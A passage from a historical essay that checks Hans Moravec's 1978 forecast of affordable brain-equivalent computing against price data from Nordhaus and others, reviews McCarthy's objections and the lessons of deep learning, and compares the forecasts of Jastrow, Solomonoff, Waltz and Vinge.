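Moravec's later price history, based on whole computers, shows slower progress than his transistor chart. In his 1998 book, Moravec wrote that computing power had doubled every two years through the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year after that. The accompanying chart shows power for a given cost. Over ten years, doubling every two years gives a 32-fold gain, and doubling every 18 months gives a hundredfold gain. Applying each rate to its own period gives a gain of about eightyfold from 1978 to 1988, and a thousandfold by 1992.

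One reason for the difference is that a computer contains more than transistors. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) reconstructed the inflation-adjusted cost of computation from data on 253 devices. He noted that in late 2005 a personal computer priced at $809 contained a processor worth $218. The rest paid for disks, ports, software, assembly and the case, which he thought unlikely to have become cheaper as quickly as processors.

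Nordhaus estimated a separate rate of decline for each decade. From 1975 to 1985 the cost of computation fell by only about 19% a year, more slowly than in any other decade after the Second World War. At that rate it fell roughly threefold between 1978 and 1983, while Moravec had predicted a hundredfold fall. From 1985 to 1995 it fell by about 52% a year, or fortyfold in five years. The surge Moravec expected therefore came about seven years late and was less steep. Nordhaus's rates give a 42-fold gain between 1978 and 1988, and they also reach a thousandfold in 1992.

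The slow decade is less certain than these figures suggest. Nordhaus could not determine exactly when or why progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s. He also gave one average rate for 1945 to 1980 and a much faster one for the years after 1980. At those rates, computing would have become about 350 times cheaper between 1978 and 1988. But the second average combines the early 1980s with the very fast years that followed, so his rates by decade are the better guide to when the surge began.

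Moravec's long-run trend has held up much better. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* includes a data set by Rieber and Muehlhauser in which the instructions per second that a dollar buys grew about tenfold every five years from 1940 to 2014. Moravec also claimed that progress was in no danger of slackening in the foreseeable future. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 and found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed. Without the surge, Moravec's long-run trend would have given a date of 1993, close to the year in which both price histories reach a thousandfold improvement.

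### When a million dollars was enough

In 1993, however, a million dollars was still far too little to buy the trillion operations a second that Moravec had equated with a brain. According to Nordhaus, even the fastest supercomputer in June of that year reached only 59.7 billion floating-point operations a second, about a seventeenth of that figure.

In 2004, Moravec described a machine that did meet his target. Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers for about six million dollars, which he called a record low. The cluster performed more than ten trillion operations a second in a benchmark, or about 1.7 trillion per million dollars. If price-performance was doubling every year, a million dollars would first have bought one trillion operations a second in about 2003, 25 years after the essay and 15 years after the predicted date.

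Calculating from the price of personal computers gives nearly the same year. According to Moravec's 1998 book, they cost a few thousand dollars in 1997 and ran at more than 100 MIPS. At $2,500 each, a million dollars would have bought 400 of them, for a total of 40,000 MIPS. That is a twenty-fifth of the million MIPS he needed, and with yearly doubling the total would reach a million in about 2002.

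The cluster also supports Moravec's preference for many cheap machines over one expensive one. Nordhaus puts the price of an IBM supercomputer in 2002 at about $30,000 per billion floating-point operations a second. At Virginia Tech the same speed cost about $600. Two years of progress account for only a small part of that fiftyfold difference. The number of computers in the cluster was close to the thousand that Moravec had considered sufficient in 1976.

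Dividing a problem among processors has since become a normal way to make computers faster. Coyle and Hampton found that after about 2005 processors' speed on a single task grew more slowly, but the number of tasks they could complete in a given time kept rising as fast as before until about 2015. The gains came largely from putting several processors on one chip.

### Where the missing years went

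The thousandfold fall took until 1992 instead of 1988 because the surge was delayed. It then took another eleven years for a million dollars to buy a trillion operations a second. Some of that time comes from Moravec's starting point, and the rest from differences in how people measure computers and money.

The LSI-11 was much slower than Moravec thought. McCallum rates computers against the VAX 11/780, the conventional standard for one MIPS, and puts the KA-10 at 0.2 and the LSI-11 at 0.0185, which makes the KA-10 about eleven times as fast. The two ratings come from different tests, but McCallum lists three other machines with results from both, and their ratings agree to within about 50%, so most of the difference is probably real. Moravec's price may also have been too low. McCallum lists a complete computer with this processor at $3,000, whereas Moravec assumed bulk prices for the processor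 and memory alone.

Other differences make the 2004 cluster look less powerful than it was. Moravec's budget was in 1978 dollars, and US consumer prices nearly tripled between then and 2004. Benchmarks for large scientific computers also usually count floating-point operations, each worth about three ordinary instructions by Nordhaus's conversion factors. Finally, if McCallum's rating of the KA-10 is right, the target of a million KA-10s would be only 200 billion instructions a second, rather than a trillion.

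The table converts each correction into years, assuming that price-performance doubles every year, which is close to the rate in the 1990s.

| Correction | Factor | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| LSI-11 slower than assumed | 11 | 3.5 years after 1992 |
| LSI-11 system dearer than assumed | up to 3 | up to 1.6 years more |
| Inflation from 1978 to 2004 | 2.9 | 1.5 years before 2003 |
| Floating-point operations worth more than instructions | 3.2 | 1.7 years earlier still |
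| KA-10 slower than one MIPS | 5 | 2.3 years earlier still |

The first two corrections make the 1992 date later, at about 1997, and the other three make the 2003 date earlier, at about 1998. The agreement is partly luck, since each factor is rough, but it suggests that these corrections account for most of the eleven-year gap. The hardware was about ten years late when measured in 1978 dollars and real KA-10s, and about fifteen years late when measured as a trillion floating-point operations a second for a million dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

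Moravec's forecast also assumed that someone would spend a million dollars on a single machine for AI, which became less likely over time. In his 1998 book he recalled that AI researchers had used ten-million-dollar computers in the mid-1960s but only $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, so a researcher in 1988 had about a hundredth of the forecast budget. Even if prices had fallen exactly as predicted, $10,000 would have bought a hundredth of a brain's power, or 10,000 MIPS. In *The big freeze*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the typical AI program still had about one MIPS. Several supercomputers passed ten trillion operations a second in the early 2000s, but he noted that none of them was available for work on robots.

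## Whether faster hardware would be enough

The forecast also assumed that software would keep pace with the hardware. Moravec gave most of his reasons for this assumption in the essay's "Harangue" passage, which he carried over from the 1976 paper with few changes.

### Why Moravec expected the programs to follow

Moravec argued that intelligence cannot be extremely hard to build because it evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a hydra, with only a simple nerve net. Vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses and squid) later developed large brains and eyes separately. He described a film of an octopus that found a lobster in a corked fishbowl, probed the bowl for a long time, then wrapped a tentacle around the cork and pulled. Birds are more closely related to us, but they use different parts of the brain for some kinds of learning that mammals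 do with the cortex. Because evolution works by trial and error, he thought engineers should be able to match it in about the time other technologies had taken.

Moravec also explained how trial and error could get so far. The number of ways to assemble a device grows exponentially with the number of parts, so trying them all soon becomes hopeless. Perfecting small assemblies first and then combining them is much quicker. For example, a device with 100 parts, each of two possible types, has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. If a designer can perfect ten groups of ten parts separately, the search takes 10 × 2¹⁰ trials, or about 10,000, plus more to fit the groups together. In 1978 he added that nothing found in nature can be impossibly difficult to design.

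This saving is possible only if someone can tell whether a part is good before the whole device is finished. A programmer can test an edge detector by itself, but nobody in 1978 could list the parts of common sense, let alone test them one at a time.

Evolution also provides only weak evidence about how easily human-level intelligence can arise. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that any species able to ask this question must live on a planet where such intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Our own existence is therefore poor evidence that it evolves easily. Octopuses and crows are better evidence, because people could be here without them, but they have neither engineering nor anything like human language.

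Moravec compared AI with flight to argue that computing power should come first. Birds, bats and insects had proved that flight was possible long before people flew. Flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" with a weak engine, he wrote, but with enough power even a shingle will fly. Engineers could then improve their aircraft by flying bad ones. He thought AI researchers were trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles because their computers were too weak to get a bad one off the ground.

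The history of flight only partly supports Moravec. His example of too little power was a steam-powered aircraft built by Samuel Langley. In December 1903 Langley tried again with a petrol engine of about 52 horsepower, and his aircraft fell into the Potomac River at launch. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew a machine of similar weight with about 12 horsepower. They had compared wing shapes in a wind tunnel and spent years learning to control gliders. They still needed a light engine, but Langley's extra power did not make up for the problems he had not solved.

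Moravec's other two reasons concern programming. Faster computers would let researchers compare rival methods by experiment, whereas he had to wait hours to judge one change to the cart's program. They would also make programs easier to write. On a computer 100 times faster, a researcher could use interpreted Lisp, which is slow to run but quick to write, without losing speed.

Moravec also expected programs to help improve other programs. Compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine code, could use more computing time to make that code efficient. Algebra programs could speed up theoretical work. Each gain would improve the tools used to produce the next one. He thought the results would be clumsy at first but would become as good as anything designed from theory, and would do so sooner because machines would have done more of the work.

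Something like this happened in computer design. Moravec reported in 1998 that workstations had replaced drafting boards and that more and more design steps ran automatically. The time needed to bring out a new generation of computers fell from two years at the start of the 1980s to less than nine months. But chip designers can measure whether a chip does what they want, and researchers working on common sense had no such measure.

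### McCarthy's objections

McCarthy had helped write the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. According to the proposal, the main obstacle was people's inability to write the right programs, not the power of the machines. Moravec's disagreement with this view was partly generational, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), a Spanish-language report on a *New York* magazine profile of him. Older researchers thought of the mind as conscious, abstract reasoning, while Moravec thought the key lay in perception and movement, which take a lot of computation that people never notice.

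In 1978 Moravec accused AI researchers of keeping quiet about their lack of computing power. He wrote that they felt they could do nothing about it and feared losing funding if AI came to look impractical.

McCarthy's reply to the 1976 paper, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, is less than a page long. He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, with a billion times the available computing power, which was a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. He also thought that existing computers, programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power" that Moravec proposed.

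These three statements are consistent because more power may save time even if it is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. Researchers who cannot find an efficient method may find a wasteful one sooner. But if power only speeds up research, knowing when the hardware will become affordable is not enough to predict when the research will succeed. Moravec's date depended on the stronger claim that researchers could turn the power into ability almost as soon as they had it.

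McCarthy's doubt was about the ideas, so a better estimate of the brain's computing power would not have answered it either. A billion KA-10s would execute 10¹⁵ instructions a second, the same number as Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

He also objected to an argument he found on the paper's third page, that neural nets must be a good design because animals have them. He replied that evolution cannot reach every design an engineer can, though he added that he might have misunderstood the point. His objection does not affect Moravec's main argument from evolution, which was that engineers can build what evolution has built. That may be true even if engineers can also build much that evolution cannot.

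Brute force means solving a problem with large amounts of computation instead of a clever method. Moravec had written that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only the weakness of the machines made them impractical. McCarthy called this "simply false", but Moravec left the sentence unchanged in 1978.

The claim is true of some problems. A chess program can follow the possible moves and replies as far ahead as time allows, and a theorem-proving program can derive one statement after another until it reaches the one to be proved. Both methods gained from faster machines, as Moravec reported in 1998. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second and looked ahead fourteen half-moves on average. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer,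 and would have needed almost five years on a one-MIPS computer.

The rules of chess and mathematics define success exactly, so a program can check whether it has found a checkmate or a valid proof. Nobody could write down a rule for checking whether a program had correctly understood a photograph, so a faster computer could not solve that problem by searching more quickly.

### McCarthy's test

McCarthy saw a way to check the brute-force claim for vision without waiting for better computers. A slow computer running a correct program reaches the same answer as a fast one, only later. Moravec's vision estimate assumed a thousand operations on every picture, each of which took a KA-10 160 seconds. A complete treatment of one picture would therefore take

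1,000 × 160 = 160,000 seconds,

or about 44 hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that amount of computer time. On the newer KL-10, which he took to be five times as fast, the job would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. He concluded that the brute-force solution to vision should be demonstrable.

The test would have been easier still with a picture from the cart, which had only a sixteenth as many points. A thousand operations on it would have taken 10,000 seconds, less than three hours. The larger picture would also have filled nearly all of a KA-10's memory, a problem the smaller one avoids.

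Moravec could have replied that a demonstration requires a finished program, and finishing one takes many tests. He made this point in the vision section of the 1978 essay, where he complained about waiting hours for the cart's program. The complaint is not in the vision section of the 1976 paper, so he may have added it in answer to McCarthy, though he did not say so. At 44 hours a picture, a trial on thirty pictures would take nearly eight weeks, and a researcher could test only six or seven changes a year.

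Moravec might also have said that his estimate was too low. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and vision accounts for a tenth of them, as he assumed, then processing ten pictures a second takes 10¹³ operations per picture.

| Job | Machine | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One picture of 256 by 256 points | KA-10 | 2.8 hours |
| One picture of a million points | KL-10, by McCarthy's rating | 9 hours |
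| One picture of a million points | KA-10 | 44 hours |
| Thirty pictures of a million points | KA-10 | 8 weeks |
| One picture, if it takes 10¹³ operations | One-MIPS computer | 4 months |

The first reply is a good explanation of why weak computers made it hard to find a method for vision, but Moravec had written that the methods were known. If he had known which thousand operations to apply and what to do with the results, he could have demonstrated a method in two days. The second reply would explain why nobody had done so, but accepting it means giving up the figures his ten-year forecast depended on.

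Later research on one part of the problem, finding three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene, showed that McCarthy was right that better programs could have done much more with the machines of 1976. Moravec wrote in 1998 that several programs had found such objects, such as parts in a bin, by working for "an hour or so at 10 MIPS". The same work would have taken about ten hours on a one-MIPS computer, and a day or two on a KA-10 with enough memory. But researchers wrote these programs after they had faster machines to develop them on, as Moravec would have expected.

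### Thirty years at one MIPS

In a 1998 paper, Moravec supplied the evidence that his 1970s essays lacked. He argued that AI had made little progress between 1960 and 1990 because researchers had hardly any more computing power in 1990 than in 1960.

In the 1950s the few AI centres had some of the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which provided a good fraction of one MIPS. Disappointing results then reduced support for the field, and its machines in the 1960s, which cost a few million dollars, were about as fast as those of the 1950s. When military funding declined in the 1970s, laboratories kept their ageing PDP-10s. Stanford had a faster KL-10, which Moravec rated at only 1.5 MIPS, but it was a gift from the manufacturer. Many groups bought VAX computers for $100,000 each in the early 1980s, and individual researchers had their own workstations by the middle of the decade.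 Both types of machine ran at about one MIPS. By 1990 a cheap personal computer was just as fast, so laboratories could no longer save money by buying slower machines.

The speed available to a single AI program rose to 30 million instructions per second by 1994 and 500 million by 1998. Moravec thought the results came quickly, with programs reading text, recognising speech and translating languages, and robots driving across the country. He also matched the abilities of vision programs to the computing speeds they required.

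| Speed | What vision programs could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex patches of grey, as in guided bombs and early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

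These speeds are for working in real time. The last entry is inferred from the slow programs that took an hour at 10 MIPS. Moravec wrote that beyond that, research careers were too short and computer memories too small for more elaborate experiments.

Programs also changed in kind as computers became faster. At one MIPS, the best ones were small and carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could test its data against many hypotheses, and it had so many adjustable numbers that a learning procedure could set them better than a programmer could. Moravec's example was software for reading printed text, which relied at 10 MIPS on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, it could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best programs learned everything that way. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, had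 learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers.

The plateau explains why thirty years of falling prices did so little for AI, but it does not show how much of the later progress was due to speed. Methods also improved in the 1990s, and more recorded speech and scanned text became available. Chess is a better comparison because it avoided the plateau: computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily from very poor play in 1956 to world champion level in 1997. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. But chess had a known brute-force method from the start, so its progress cannot show that speed would have been enough for vision or common sense.

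### What deep learning showed

A neural network from 2012 provides a better case for comparing the two men's views. Neural networks consist of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In training, the network processes examples, and its weights are changed slightly each time to reduce its errors. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of units.

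*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes a network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories, using 1.2 million labelled examples. In that year's ImageNet competition, the correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Most of its design followed ideas from the 1980s. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards, and the researchers expected better results simply from faster cards and more data.

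Each card could perform at most about 1.5 trillion operations a second. If the cards ran at a third of that speed, training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A one-MIPS computer would need about 16,000 years to perform that many. A million such computers working together, the machine Moravec wanted by 1988, would need six days.

Using the finished network takes far less computation than training it. One pass over a photograph requires about 1.4 billion operations, which would take a one-MIPS computer less than half an hour. A KA-10's memory held only 262,144 words, so it would have had to read the network's 60 million weights from disk or tape. Even so, the calculation would have fitted easily within McCarthy's 44 hours.

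McCarthy was therefore right, at least about this task, that the computers of his day could do much more with the right program. Moravec was right that researchers would find that program sooner with a million times the power, because here a computer found most of it by adjusting the weights. But power alone was not enough even to sort photographs, which is only a small part of seeing. It also took a training method that did not become widely known until 1986, ten years after McCarthy had doubted the ideas of the time, and a million labelled photographs, which nobody in the 1970s had.

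Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and reward, drew a general lesson from such cases in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped for a while. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, those programs were later overtaken by search and learning, general methods that could use ever more computing power. Sutton's history supports Moravec's view of the direction of progress. It gives less support to a forecast with a specific date, because someone first has to find a general method that keeps improving as computers do, and the essay gives no way to estimate how long that takes.

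*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) compared programs that predict text, from 2012 to 2023, to measure how much algorithms and computing power each contributed to their improvement. Better algorithms greatly reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, but growth in computing power contributed more to the overall improvement.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned whether progress in algorithms can be separated from progress in hardware. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small experiments on important innovations, combined with published estimates for others, accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computation, above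 all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

Suppose, for example, that a new method's saving grows as the tenth root of the amount of computation, and that it saves nothing on a job of 10¹² operations, which would take a one-MIPS computer twelve days. On a job of 10²⁴ operations the same method would save a factor of 16, but a researcher in 1978 could never have found that out. This strengthens Moravec's case for experiments on fast machines. It also counts against treating software as something that develops separately from hardware and only has to keep pace with it.

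### Moravec on neural networks in 2026

Moravec did not expect neural networks to succeed. Dan Kagan-Kans interviewed him for the *New York* profile, published in July 2026, and was the first reporter in years to do so, according to Understanding AI's *Introducing Dan Kagan-Kans*. Infobae reports that Moravec had expected advanced AI to consist of hand-designed modules, each programmed for a particular ability. He considered Hinton's work on neural networks, done a few metres from his office at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, a dead end. A Chinese account of the interview, Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), also says he had expected modules, and adds that he was surprised by how quickly neural networks became able to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human.

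According to Infobae, Kagan-Kans's explanation is that neither Hinton nor anyone else knew enough about the brain to model it accurately, but the networks worked anyway. Kagan-Kans thinks Moravec's emphasis on computing power was brilliant, even though his forecasting method was crude.

Moravec misjudged neural networks, but he did expect learning to be important. In 1998 he argued that the human brain must learn most of its detailed structure, because a genome of a few billion bits is too small to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons. He wrote that robot programs were also coming to rely on learning and already took most of their content from examples. He expected manufacturers to train these programs on large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, and then copy the results into every machine they sold. Companies now train large neural networks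 in much the same way, using far more computing power than it takes to run one copy.

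## Other forecasts drawn from hardware trends

Moravec was one of several scientists who used the growth of computing power to predict when intelligent machines would arrive. The astronomer Robert Jastrow made such a forecast in *Time* magazine in 1978, followed by Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning, in 1985 and the computer scientist David Waltz in 1988. All of them expected affordable hardware to match the brain within a few decades, but they disagreed about how fast computers were improving, how large the remaining gap was, and how soon the programs would be ready.

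### Jastrow's new form of life

Jastrow, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, wrote in *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's* that computer power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946. He divided this history into four generations of components, from vacuum tubes to the chips of 1978. He expected a fifth generation in the 1980s and a sixth in the 1990s, when silicon would begin to match the human brain in compactness and reasoning power. He predicted that in about fifteen years, or around 1993, people would see the computer as "an emergent form of life".

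The essay gives no figure for the brain's computing power, but Jastrow's dates imply one. At his rate, computers would be about 30 times as powerful by 1990 and about 400 times as powerful by 1999, so the brain would have to be about 30 to 400 times as powerful as the best computers of 1978. Moravec thought the gap was much larger, estimating that the largest scientific computers of the time were ten thousand times too slow. At Jastrow's rate, closing that gap would have taken 32 years, until 2010.

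Jastrow hardly treated programming as an obstacle. He wrote that the best computers could already follow an argument and hold conversations that fooled people. He also thought programmers could give a machine drives when useful, and cited Arthur Samuel's work on checkers. Jastrow said Samuel's computers learned slowly from playing each other until Samuel made them think further ahead whenever they were losing. But a rule for searching more deeply in checkers is of no use outside the game. Moravec's survey of AI from the same year was much more sober.

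Jastrow expected people to work in partnership with ultra-intelligent machines, but not for long, because computers were improving with no natural limit in sight while the human brain had not grown in 100,000 years. He predicted that a new species, probably made of silicon, would arise out of humanity and surpass it. He estimated from the history of life that this would take about a million years. He did not explain why it would take so long if computers would become a form of life in only fifteen years.

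Jastrow returned to the subject in his book *The Enchanted Loom* (1981). According to a palaeontologist's review in The New York Review of Books (1982), he argued that size had been the main obstacle to building a machine with human abilities. A vacuum-tube computer equal even to an early human ancestor would have been several times larger than New York, but chips would soon make a human-sized machine with human abilities possible. He suggested that a person might then empty his mind into one and become immortal.

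The reviewer thought this might well be broadly right, but he rejected Jastrow's claim that intelligence had risen steadily throughout the history of life. He pointed out that most multicellular creatures are insects and that bacteria have looked much the same for three billion years. Even a real trend in evolution would not be evidence about computers, because they do not reproduce. His objection does not apply to Moravec, who used evolution to argue that intelligence could be built, not that it had to keep increasing.

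Christopher Evans's *The Mighty Micro* (1979), a popular British book and television series, forecast how cheap microprocessors would change society. Evans predicted self-driving cars, robotic lawn mowers and, eventually, machines far more intelligent than people.

### Solomonoff's workforce of machines

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) was less confident than Jastrow about programs. He thought the most serious bottleneck was the lack of a general theory of problem solving. Finding one might take from 1 to 50 years, though 2 to 25 was much more likely. In his view, too few researchers were working on theory, and good students were leaving it because of the commercial success of expert systems, programs that apply facts and rules from a particular field.

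Within five or ten years of the theory, he expected machines that could improve themselves and read almost any English text. He expected a machine to match human problem-solving ability in several fields, such as mathematics and science, a few years after that. If "a few" means three, the likelier dates for this machine are 1995 to 2023, and the full range is 1994 to 2048.

In Solomonoff's forecast, the date of the first human-level machine depends mainly on theory, and hardware matters more for what happens afterwards. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and he expected the price to halve every four years. After twenty years, it would cost about $300,000. Training the first machine would be expensive, but its memory could be copied into the next.

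By his estimate, only several thousand people were advancing computer science, so ten thousand machines would have about the same capacity as all of them. He expected that many about ten years after the first. The machines would then work on better computers, which would make further machines cheaper. His model of this process has four quantities:

- *c* is the size of the computer science community, including machines. It starts at 1.
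- *x* is the computing power that one dollar buys. It also starts at 1.
- *R* is the rate of spending on machines. If *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has.
- *A* measures how strongly the community's size affects the growth of *x*.

Two equations connect them:

d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

The first means that the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. By the second, the price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff wanted *x* to double every four years when *c* is 1, so he set *A* = ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173. When *c* reaches 2, *x* doubles every two years. Combining the equations gives

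d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A* × (*c*² − 1) / 2.

The community therefore grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size. A quantity that grows this way becomes infinite in a finite time, unlike one that grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its size.

Solomonoff worked out an example that starts in 2025. If the cost halved every four years for forty years, ten thousand machines would cost about $100 million instead of $100 billion. Spending $10 million a year would then buy a tenth of a community in the first year, so *R* is 0.1. Solving the equation for this case gives the following results.

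| Years after 2025 | Size of community | Computing power per dollar | Time for price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 | 2 weeks |
| 11.0 | infinite | infinite | none |

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point. He still thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years, by about 2036. Most of this growth would come from the machines' own research. If prices only kept halving every four years, the same spending would make the community about four times as large.

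The budget matters much less. Increasing spending tenfold shortens the time to infinity from 11 years to 4.6, while cutting it to a tenth of the original amount lengthens the time to 21.5 years.

The weak point is the assumption that twice as many researchers make computing cheaper twice as fast. It does not fit the slowdown that Nordhaus found between 1975 and 1985, when computer science was not shrinking. Solomonoff suggested in an afterthought that more computing might have an even stronger effect than he had assumed, because people have to share ideas in words, while the parts of one large machine could share everything they contain. He also admitted that his price for brain-like hardware might be three to ten times too low, which would delay his dates by six to thirteen years.

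Solomonoff expected people to keep making the decisions. A community a hundred times as large might produce a century's inventions in a year, and he doubted that society could absorb them. He hoped the machines would explain each technology and predict the results of social policies. He thought people would be foolish to use a technology they still could not understand.

### Schwartz's brain estimate and Waltz's dates

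Two articles in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of the American scholarly journal *Daedalus*, gave both a brain estimate and a date based on it. Jastrow gave no brain estimate, and Solomonoff gave only a price.

The estimate came from Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University. He counted each signal from a neuron as one bit and assumed that each of 100 billion neurons sends about 100 bits a second. This gives ten trillion bits a second, a quarter of Moravec's 1978 figure. But Schwartz also estimated how much work neurons do on the signals they receive, which Moravec had left out. A neuron with ten thousand inputs combines them about 100 times a second, and he thought imitating this would take ten million arithmetic operations a second. That comes to 10¹⁸ operations a second for the whole brain, a million times Moravec's first estimate.

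Schwartz warned that many of his figures were uncertain by a factor of about 100, and that far less computing might be enough if someone discovered what the brain's activity accomplishes. He did not predict a date for AI. He expected the largest supercomputers of the next decade to reach a trillion operations a second at most, and he doubted that neuroscience could soon guide the design of brain-like computers. He wrote that "we know essentially nothing" about how the brain works outside the sensory systems.

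Waltz, who taught at Brandeis University and was a senior scientist at Thinking Machines Corporation, used Schwartz's estimate to calculate a date. The company's Connection Machine had up to 65,536 small processors working together, much as Moravec had proposed in 1976. Its designer, Daniel Hillis, called supercomputing "an enabling technology for artificial intelligence" in Time's *Fast and Smart*.

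A Connection Machine cost about four million dollars. Waltz allowed a budget of twenty million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer of the day, which would buy five. He rated the five together at 1.8 × 10¹³ bits a second and the brain at four million times as much. If computing power grew a thousandfold every ten years, the wait would be

*T* = 10 × log 4,000,000 / log 1,000 = 22 years,

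which gives 2010, close to the 2012 that Waltz published. The thousandfold growth was the stated goal of a US military research programme rather than a past trend.

Waltz calculated the cost of memory separately. He put the brain's capacity at 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes, which would have cost about $20 trillion in 1988. The price of memory had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years, so he expected this much memory to cost $20 million in another thirty, or around 2017. He took the brain's capacity from Schwartz, whose assumptions about single synapses lead to a smaller number. A thousand trillion synapses at five bytes each hold 5 × 10¹⁵ bytes, an eighth of what Waltz used. With the smaller number, the date would be four or five years earlier.

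By Waltz's figures, ten million dollars would have bought hardware equivalent to one eight-millionth of a human brain in 1988. In 1985, Solomonoff had assumed that the same sum would buy the equivalent of a whole brain.

Waltz thought hardware would probably be the easiest part of building intelligent machines, because nobody yet had a science of how minds work, so he did not expect them as soon as the hardware was ready. Rules written by hand would not be enough. A rule that birds can fly needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds, birds with their feet stuck in cement, and so on without end. Adding programmers would not solve the problem either. Waltz cited the software engineer Frederick Brooks, who argued from his work at IBM that adding people does not speed up a software project. If research resembles programming in this respect, Brooks's argument also counts against Solomonoff's equation.

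A truly intelligent system would therefore have to learn much of its structure from experience. Waltz thought this might take as long as the twenty years a person needs to grow up, and that researchers would need more than one attempt. At that pace, an attempt begun in 2017 would end in 2037. He was probably too cautious about the time needed, because a computer can go through examples much faster than a child; Krizhevsky's image network was trained in less than a week.

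Waltz expected intelligent machines to seem alien to people. They might have perfect recall but would lack human emotions and motives unless designers added them. People could also copy one machine into many, all with the same past. He thought such machines were likely enough to justify starting policy research at once.

### How much the growth rate matters

At Moravec's long-run rate of tenfold every five years, a thousandfold gap closes in 15 years. At Jastrow's rate of tenfold every eight years, it would take 24 years, which moves the date from 1993 to 2002. The two rates measure slightly different things, since Moravec followed prices and Jastrow wrote of computer power without mentioning cost.

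The differences increase with the size of the gap. The last column shows when each rate would have closed the four-millionfold gap that Waltz calculated in 1988.

| Forecaster | Assumed growth | Time to close a thousandfold gap | Date for Waltz's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz | Thousandfold every 10 years | 10 years | 2010 |
| Moravec | Tenfold every 5 years | 15 years | 2021 |
| Jastrow | Tenfold every 8 years | 24 years | 2041 |
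| Solomonoff | Twofold every 4 years | 40 years | 2076 |

Moravec's rate best fits the record from 1940 to 2014, but Waltz's best fits the years just after his forecast. Nordhaus's figures for 1985 to 1995 amount to a roughly 1,500-fold gain. Solomonoff's rate was reasonable when he chose it, because costs had recently been halving only about every three years, but he projected that rate forward just as the slow decade was ending.

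### Predictions without a hardware estimate

In January 1983, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge published a well-known prediction in the magazine *Omni* that did not depend on a hardware calculation. He calls the piece his first in print on the singularity in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the passage reproduced in Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he wrote that people would "soon" create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a kind of singularity, after which the world would pass far beyond human understanding. The passage gives no date for this and no estimate of computing power.

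Ten years after his 1983 column, Vinge (1993) predicted in *The coming technological Singularity* that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, largely because hardware had improved so steadily. He thought writing the software would probably involve many false starts, so he expected self-aware machines only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. In a 2005 talk, he also presented the 1983 column as a scenario in which exponential hardware growth continues.

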